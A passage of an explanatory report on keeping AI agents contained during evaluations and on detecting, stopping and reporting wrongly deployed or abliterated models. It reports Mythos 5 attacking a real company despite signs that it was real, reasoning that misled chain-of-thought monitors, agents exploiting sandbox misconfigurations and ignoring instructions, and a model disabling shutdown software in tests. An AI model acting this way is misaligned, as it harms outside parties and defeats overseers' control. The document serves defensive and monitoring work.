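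Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Other test organisations may have isolated their agents better or simply been luckier. METR (2026) says an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

### Whether the models were also at fault

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September it had changed its mind. It now thinks that the models' reasoning was biased towards believing they were in a simulation, and that they pursued the task recklessly.

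It based this partly on resampling, or restarting a model from a point in the transcript, sometimes after editing what the model has seen. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model's decision to stop had looked encouraging in July, but the model carried on in most of the reruns.

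Irregular disagrees, at least about the incident with the company name. It argues that the real company was so poorly protected that most leading models could have broken in, so the incident shows nothing notable about any particular model's abilities or behaviour. The argument is fair about ability but less convincing about behaviour, since being able to break in doesn't explain why a model would go ahead after recognising that the company was real.

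Both companies could be right that better isolation would have prevented most of this, as Anthropic itself says. In Anthropic's later simulation of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved in similar ways about 30% of the time. Despite this large improvement, isolation is still necessary, because no company should leave a connection open and rely on a model that fails that often. Anthropic warns that these results may not carry over to real systems, partly because the newer models correctly said they were in a simulation.

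### Preparing a test run

Anthropic paused hacking tests of unreleased models by outside firms, then resumed them with new rules for those firms. On 16 October 2026, American government agencies published voluntary guidance that uses the term "super intelligence" for highly capable AI. The rules, the guidance and Irregular's lessons together suggest a procedure that would also suit a company testing a booking agent.

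1. **Deny outbound connections by default.** Engineers list the few connections the test needs and block everything else. Anthropic's rules normally allow only the connection to the model itself, with the access key stored outside the environment. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the government guidance also recommends a strict list, with permitted traffic passing through a monitored gateway.
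2. **Issue credentials that work only in the test.** An engineer should try each one against the production system and confirm that the system rejects it. The credentials should expire when the test ends.
3. **Use addresses that belong to nobody.** Internet standards reserve endings such as `.test` and `.invalid`, which nobody can register. If these would make the exercise too obviously fake, the company can register the invented name itself, so that no stranger can own it.
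4. **Test the isolation from inside.** A program on each machine in the exercise tries to contact a server that the company owns outside. Every attempt should fail.
5. **Tell the agent its limits and give it a way to stop.** Somebody should confirm that the task is possible and that the practice target is online. The agent also needs a command that ends the run.
6. **Name one person who signs off the check.** The release tool should refuse to start the run without that person's result for this environment, from the same day.
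7. **Stop the run automatically if an outside connection appears.** The stop should cut the network and the agent's access to the model, then alert a person.

The inside test can easily make an environment look sealed when it isn't. If the outside server is switched off, every attempt fails, so the tester should contact the same server from an ordinary connected machine just before and after the test. The program should also try the server's numeric address, because blocking name lookups doesn't necessarily block connections. It has to run on the practice targets as well as on the agent's starting machine, since an agent that gets into a practice target can use whatever connection that target has.

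Domain names need checking more than once because people register new ones all the time, so Irregular now plans to recheck them before each run. If testers register a name themselves, no one else can take that exact spelling, but in one case a model went to a site whose name was only somewhat similar. A well-chosen name therefore makes a model less likely to go to a live site, but the block on connections is still needed.

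Anthropic wants limits written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as statements about the environment, such as "You do not have internet access". If somebody misconfigures the network, the statement becomes false and gives the agent a reason to think that a real company is fake, while the instruction still applies. Instructions are only a backup, though, because an agent can ignore them, as the PocketOS agent did.

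Either network traffic or the agent's behaviour can trigger an automatic stop. Irregular explains that behaviour is hard to monitor during a hacking test because the logs are full of attacks that the model is supposed to make, and ordinary security tools flag most of them. Anthropic also found that monitors reading Mythos 5's reasoning would have missed its incident, because the reasoning persuaded them that the environment was simulated. A rule that ends the run at any connection outside the permitted list avoids both problems, because it doesn't depend on what the agent meant to do. It will sometimes stop a harmless run, for example when a program looks for updates. Engineers should then switch off the update check instead of adding the update site to the list.

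The rule for stopping should not share a configuration file with the rule that blocks connections, or one wrong line could disable both. Anthropic has also built a classifier that blocks an action before it runs if the model appears to be looking for a way out of its sandbox (an isolated environment) or unexpectedly has internet access. When Anthropic checked its recent internal tests, it found several misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere. Such faults are therefore more common than the incidents suggest.

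### Tests that need the internet

Some tests are much less useful in a sealed environment. Irregular points out that real attackers use the internet, so a test without internet access may underestimate how much a model could help them. Developers could then release the model with safeguards that are too weak.

Giving a model access on purpose is also risky. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 had approved internet access and still took a series of unauthorised actions. Blocking all connections would have defeated the purpose of that test. Anthropic's answer is to decide with the test firm beforehand whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes outside its limits.

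A sensible compromise is to run most tests in a sealed environment with copies of the websites and software packages the model is likely to need, and to have a person watch each of the few runs that need the real internet. Watching is expensive because runs can be long. Those in the four Anthropic incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. A booking agent rarely needs to be tested on a live system, since a fake reservations database works well for testing cancellations.

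### Developer and test firm

There is a strong case for holding the test firm responsible, because it builds the environment and can inspect every machine in it. But the developer supplies a model without its usual safeguards, knows most about what that model can do, and in these cases wrongly told the model in its prompt that it had no internet access. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. Irregular acknowledges a human oversight in choosing the name and wants a clearer process for agreeing each exercise's set-up with customers.

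Anthropic's attitude is useful because shared responsibility can leave a check undone. The developer might write on its checklist that the test firm provides isolation, while the test firm writes on its own that the customer specifies the network. Both can complete their checklists without anyone trying the connection. If each company runs an independent test that finds 90% of open connections, both will miss about 1 in 100, but if each relies on the other to test, they will miss all of them.

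Time pressure makes this more likely. Irregular says it usually has about 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation. The inside test should take minutes once somebody has written the program, so the deadline is a poor reason to skip it. But an argument about whose job it is could easily take a day, so the contract should assign the job before the model arrives.

The government guidance also calls for senior leaders to approve a test before it starts, and for outside auditors. Approving a test doesn't reveal an open connection, so approval helps only if leaders ask for the result of the inside test. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* says the guidance tells organisations to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. Organisations that expect this need more than a written assurance from a test firm.

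Legal liability is less clear. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer who founded the security company ImmuniWeb, told SC Media that prosecutors would have to investigate if a victim filed a criminal complaint. He was speaking about AI companies in general, and his comment doesn't settle how a court would divide liability between a developer and a test firm.

The developer has a practical way to enforce the check, since an outside test firm normally uses the model through the developer's servers. It can refuse to serve a model without safeguards until the environment has passed that day's inside test. If the test program tries to contact one of the developer's servers, the developer will see any attempt that gets through and can cut off the model immediately. If no attempt gets through, that doesn't prove the environment was sealed, because the program might never have run, so the developer should also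 ask for the program's log and occasionally send an engineer to watch the test.

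## Detecting and stopping the wrong model

Release checks happen before a model starts work. If they all miss a mistake, somebody has to notice that the wrong model is running, and it can be very hard to tell from the right one.

Prime Intellect hosts AI models for other companies. Its *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* describes how an intruder replaced one of its deployments of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash with an abliterated copy, one modified to reduce or remove refusals. The copy answered requests for 53 hours and 11 minutes, from 01:24 UTC on 8 November until 06:35 UTC on 10 November.

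Prime Intellect later tested the modified weights. They did as well as the original on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and on τ-bench, which tests agents that use tools. But they hardly ever refused a harmful request.

| Set of harmful prompts | Approved model refused | Modified copy refused |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 98 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| StrongREJECT | 304 of 313 | 2 of 313 |
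| HarmBench | 198 of 240 | 0 of 240 |

This was an attack, but an accident could look the same to users. The intruder used weights that anyone can download and didn't change the tokenizer, chat template or serving configuration. If an engineer downloaded the same weights for a safety experiment and released them to customers by mistake, those customers would get the same answers. Prime Intellect doesn't explain how it discovered the substitution.

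### Checking the machine

An abliterated copy normally has as many parameters as the original and needs as much memory, so it loads without any sign of trouble. But its digest is different, so a program can detect the copy by checking that digest against the one in the release manifest.

The digest has to describe the weights in use. Suppose an engineer replaces the wrong file on a server with the right one but forgets to restart the model. A check of the disk will then pass, even though the wrong weights are still in memory. It's safer for the serving software to compute the digest as it reads the weights and report that value until the model stops.

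Customers' requests can go to the wrong place even when a server's digest is correct. The intruder at Prime Intellect used a proxy, a program that relays requests, and an ordinary routing error can also misdirect them. The serving software can attach its digest to every answer so that the gateway can compare it with the expected one. This check can reveal routing errors, but an intruder could forge the digest.

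A company can also repeat attestation, the hardware-signed check run at start-up, every hour or so. This detects a machine that has restarted with different software, but it misses wrong weights if the measurements don't include them.

Sometimes an engineer finds a model file whose digest matches nothing on record. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) describes an audit that checks such files for abliteration, one way of removing a model's refusals, by comparing the model's internal activations and weights with those of a reference model. On model families the audit hadn't seen before, its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on modified and unmodified files) was 89%. Other ways of removing refusals may leave different traces. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) treats DarkIdol, a model that isn't abliterated,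 as a case that activations alone may not reveal. The engineer should therefore also test how the model responds to harmful prompts.

### Ten refusal prompts

A company could send ten harmful prompts to a server every hour and sound an alarm if the model refuses five or fewer. If the approved model refuses 98% of such prompts, it will cause a false alarm about once in 1.3 million tests, or once every 150 years. A modified model that refuses 1% will pass about once in 5 billion tests. This test would probably reveal a substitution like Prime Intellect's within an hour.

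These figures assume the ten results are independent, which is doubtful. If all ten prompts are about explosives, a small change in how the model treats that subject could affect every result. An update might also change the wording of refusals and cause the scoring program to misread all ten. Repeating the same prompts every hour adds little information, because the model will tend to give the same answers. The company should choose prompts on different subjects and confirm that the approved model refuses each one reliably. Prime Intellect's approved model refused only 82.5% of the HarmBench prompts, so choosing prompts without this check would cause many more false alarms.

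The tester should also send the prompts to the model with its filters off, as in the tests before release, because if a filter blocked all ten, any model would pass.

Each server needs its own test. Suppose one of eight servers has the modified model and the gateway spreads the ten prompts at random. On average, only one or two prompts will reach that server, and the alarm will sound less than 1% of the time. Sending all ten prompts to each server takes 80 requests and will almost certainly find the modified model.

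Ten prompts are too few to reliably detect a smaller change, such as damage from compression. Suppose the refusal rate falls from 98% to 90%. An alarm that sounds when the model complies with at least two of ten prompts will catch the drop only 26% of the time. It will also sound in 1.6% of tests of the approved model, or about 140 times a year if the tests run hourly. With 100 prompts and an alarm at six or more compliant answers, the company would catch the drop 94% of the time, with about the same rate of false alarms per test.

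Checking the quality of ordinary answers is no substitute for these prompts. In one experiment in *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026), researchers replaced a 20-billion-parameter model with a different 7-billion-parameter model. A standard evaluation accepted 100% of the answers both before and after the swap.

### Testing whether two services run the same model

Customers who rent a model usually can't inspect its weights, but they can compare its answers with those from a trusted copy or with its own earlier answers. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) argues that such comparisons can detect unintended changes, but that it is much harder to prove a model's identity if the provider is determined to cheat.

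Much of this work builds on a test in *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) that checks whether two services run the same model. The tester sends the same prompts to both services several times and counts the positions at which two answers to a prompt have the same character or token. The tester then adds the average counts within each service and subtracts twice the average count between them. If two answers from the same service match at 20 positions on average, and answers from different services match at 14, the result is 20 + 20 − 28 = 12. If both services ran the same model, the result would be close to zero. To find out whether 12 could be due to chance, the tester shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and sees how often the result is at least as large.

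With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test by Gao and colleagues had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as compression, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It detected every swap between models from different families, but distinguished Llama-3 8B from Llama-3.1 8B only 76% of the time. This weakness is important because a deployment error may well confuse two versions of one model. When the researchers tested 31 commercial Llama services in the summer of 2024, 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than $1.

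*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service. The test ranks that answer against 100 answers from a trusted local copy, by how likely their words are under the local model. If the two models are the same, the service's answers should be spread evenly through the rankings. The test was good at detecting hidden instructions that told a model to ignore its restrictions, so it might also detect old instructions used by accident, as in Grok's case. It was nearly useless at detecting 8-bit copies of two of the three models.

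Zhu and colleagues also show that a harmless difference can cause a false alarm. The older test flagged one service in 100% of trials because the service dropped the space at the start of its answers. When the researchers put the space back, the rate fell to 21%.

Testing agents requires a different comparison, because much of their output is tool calls. *AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools a model chooses in set situations, and it detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of models tested. It also warns that text-based tests can wrongly indicate a substitution when an honest provider has only added its own system prompt. Someone looking for deployment errors may still want to know about an unexpected prompt, but a failed text-based test does not prove that the weights are wrong.

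### Cheap checks every hour

A large test may be too expensive to repeat every hour. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send only the letter "x", request one token along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens, and check whether the average probabilities shift. At GPT-4.1's prices, an hourly check costs $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues. Chauvin's team monitored 189 services for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. None has a confirmed cause, and two of the providers they asked said they couldn't share details. The method can't show what changed, and only 23% of the services the team could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, supplied the probabilities.

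For the other services, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to come next. Even at temperature zero, tiny rounding differences make the model output sometimes one token and sometimes the other. After a slight change in the weights, the model usually outputs the same one every time.

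A tester might have five such prompts and ask each one three times. If the model is unchanged and the two possible tokens are equally likely, there is a 1 in 4 chance that all three answers to a prompt agree, and a 1 in 1,024 chance that this happens for all five prompts. An hourly test would produce this result by chance about nine times a year. Requiring two such results in a row reduces the chance to about one in a million.

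Chauvin and Lalanne's team monitored 53 services for 23 days and found 8 lasting changes. The public changelog of one provider, Together AI, confirms that it had redirected one model's name to an entirely different model. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.52 a year per service. The researchers counted only changes that lasted at least four days, so they would have missed a 53-hour substitution. That threshold is reasonable for a survey, but a company that wants to stop a wrong model needs a much faster alarm.

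A company that runs its own models can detect a wrong model more reliably, because it can control the random numbers used to choose each token. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) give a trusted copy of the model the same random seed as the live system. More than 98% of the tokens then match, and 300 tokens are enough to detect 4-bit compression almost perfectly. The company can run this test on a sample of real traffic if it is allowed to keep the prompts and answers.

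All these tests mainly examine the model. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* points out that identifying the model does not show whether the system has the wrong tool or database, so the company still has to compare the rest of the system with its manifest.

### When only a few requests go wrong

Anthropic's routing fault initially sent 0.8% of requests for one model to the wrong servers. If each test request has an independent 0.8% chance of reaching a wrong server, the chance that *n* requests all reach the right servers is 0.992^*n*. A tester would therefore need about 373 requests for a 95% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once.

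The requests may not be independent. Anthropic's routing tended to send follow-up requests to the same server, so 373 messages in one conversation could test little more than one server. The tester should open a new session for each request.

A tester can also reach the wrong server without recognising it. If only one in five of that server's answers looks wrong, the tester needs to send about 1,870 requests for a 95% chance of seeing one of them.

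*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for detecting when the wrong model is answering. The test uses a trusted copy of the approved model to measure how unlikely the words in each answer are. It then adjusts for temperature, which affects all the answers together, and counts the answers that are still extremely unlikely. It raises an alarm if there are more of these than the approved model produces under a range of legitimate settings.

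This table gives the chance of detecting, from 200 ordinary requests, that some answers come from a model other than the approved Qwen3.8-27B.

| Source of the wrong answers | 5% wrong | 10% wrong | 25% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, an older version, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |

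The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of the 26 ordinary, honest services in the study. When the company set the tests by Gao's and Zhu's teams to tolerate the same range of settings, neither detected a 10% substitution. The company was comparing them with its own product, so the result needs independent confirmation. Even the new test might miss an old version of the right model. If 0.8% of answers were wrong, 200 requests would include only one or two wrong answers.

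Users send far more requests than any tester, so their reports can reveal faults that tests miss. But people complain about bad answers much more than about missing refusals. A customer of Prime Intellect who asked for help with a spreadsheet would probably have noticed nothing. Somebody with the authority to act on the reports also has to read them, or they will be as useless as the emails that Knight Capital's staff ignored.

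### What to do first

Once an alarm seems genuine, the operator should stop sending new requests to the affected system. The gateway can do this in seconds, and the machine can stay on for investigators to examine.

An agent in the middle of a task can keep working after the operator blocks new requests, so the operator should cut its permissions at almost the same moment. For the refunds agent, this means revoking its key to the payment system, ending open sessions and cancelling any refunds it has scheduled, all from outside the agent's machine. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* describes tests of V4.1-Flash-1017 by Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group. After a warning that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. When testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, this fell to 2%. Fangcun warns that the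 model often seemed to know it was in a test, so these rates may not apply to normal use. Still, an operator doesn't need to warn an agent before revoking its key.

The third step is to preserve evidence. Restarting the machine erases its memory, which may contain the only proof of what was running. The operator should first copy the memory, configuration and logs, and save the digest of the loaded weights. Prime Intellect examined the disks and memory of every machine involved and had records of the intruder's sessions. It keeps no logs of customers' requests, which protects their privacy but leaves it with no record of the modified model's answers. As a compromise, an operator could record the time, server and system's digest for each request, but not the text. It could then tell customers which answers came from the wrong model.

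Next, the operator should find every copy of the wrong model. Searching by name will miss a renamed file, so each machine should compute digests of its model files, including cached ones. The operator also has to block that model's digest in the registry, or the next restart may load it again.

The operator should wait until then to restore a version that has passed its checks. Knight Capital's hurried rollback spread the fault to more servers, so it's better to start with one machine, confirm its digest and settings, and run the refusal prompts on it before customers return.

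The sixth step is to review what the wrong system did. If the refunds agent wrongly paid twenty $50 refunds an hour for 53 hours, there would be 1,060 bad refunds, worth $53,000. Staff can run the approved agent on the same requests with its payment tool switched off, and start with the cases where the two agents disagree. They should also check a sample of the other cases, since both agents could make the same mistake.

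Finally, the operator tells the people affected. Prime Intellect says it contacted every affected customer and recommended that those who relied on the model's refusals review their outputs. This advice is useful to a company with a homework chatbot for teenagers, provided it kept the conversations. If people can still prevent harm, for example by cancelling a payment or ignoring medical advice, the operator should warn them as soon as the system has stopped.

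### When stopping could do harm

Stopping a misplaced model annoys people if it is a chatbot, but can injure them if it controls a vehicle or a medical device. Before stopping it, the operator has to compare the wrong model with whatever would replace it in the next few minutes.

Suppose a hospital uses a model to pick out urgent scans so that doctors read them first. With the approved model, doctors reach 95 of every 100 urgent scans in time. With the wrong version they reach 70, and with no model, reading scans in order of arrival, they reach 50. If loading the right version takes ten minutes, the hospital does better to leave the wrong one running for those ten minutes. If doctors could reach 80 without a model, the hospital should stop the wrong version immediately.

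In practice the hospital probably won't know the figure of 70, because nobody tested the wrong version on its scans. A fallback with known performance is therefore usually safer than relying on the untested version, and the hospital should measure how well it performs without the model before it has to work that way. A device that controls treatment directly, such as an insulin pump, needs a simple fallback that doesn't use the model.

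A car with the wrong driving model should stay parked. If it is already moving, it should hand control to an attentive driver or stop somewhere safe. Stopping 300 driverless cars at once could block roads and delay ambulances, so the operator might stop them in groups, starting with those in the most danger.

The operator should write these choices down in advance, along with who may order a stop. If an engineer has to find a vice-president at 3 a.m. before switching off a refunds agent, the operator will lose money during the wait. Any engineer on duty should be able to stop a system that people can manage without, and nobody should face blame for a false alarm.

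### Who has to be told

Three laws set reporting duties for serious AI incidents, but many accidental deployments would fall outside them.

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems, to the national market surveillance authority | 15 days after becoming aware, or sooner for the gravest incidents |
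| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developers of frontier models, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |

SB 53 covers models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations. Developers must report unauthorised access to a model's weights, unauthorised changes to them, or loss of control of a model if it leads to death or injury. They must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from certain dangerous uses or behaviour. A model's deception of its developer to get round controls can be reportable even if nobody is hurt, provided it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

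Loading the wrong model by accident therefore doesn't meet California's threshold by itself. A misplaced agent that injured somebody might meet it if "loss of control" includes a developer's own deployment error. The courts haven't settled whether it does. The refunds agent's $53,000 loss clearly wouldn't meet the threshold. New York's law, as amended in 2026, defines incidents in much the same way, so the answer there is probably similar, but the developer would have less time to report.

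The EU's definition fits accidents better because it depends on the result rather than anyone's intention. A serious incident is a malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. If an employer's hiring system loaded an old version that unlawfully rejected women, the incident could meet the threshold even though nobody was injured. The reporting deadline is 10 days after a death and 2 days for disrupted infrastructure. An organisation that uses a high-risk system, as a hospital might, must also inform the system's provider. These rules will have little effect until the duties for high-risk systems begin, and an amendment has postponed those duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Developers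 of general-purpose models with systemic risk already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

The substitution at Prime Intellect apparently met none of these thresholds. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per active parameter for each token of text. V4.1-Flash has 16 billion active parameters, so reaching 10^26 calculations would take about 1,000 trillion tokens, far more than any developer is known to have used. Prime Intellect reports no injuries, and New York's law wasn't yet in effect.

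An older law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, may apply sooner. Its definition of a personal data breach includes accidental loss, alteration and disclosure. If a misplaced agent, whatever the size of its model, shows one hotel guest's booking to another, the hotel may have to tell the data protection authority within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk.
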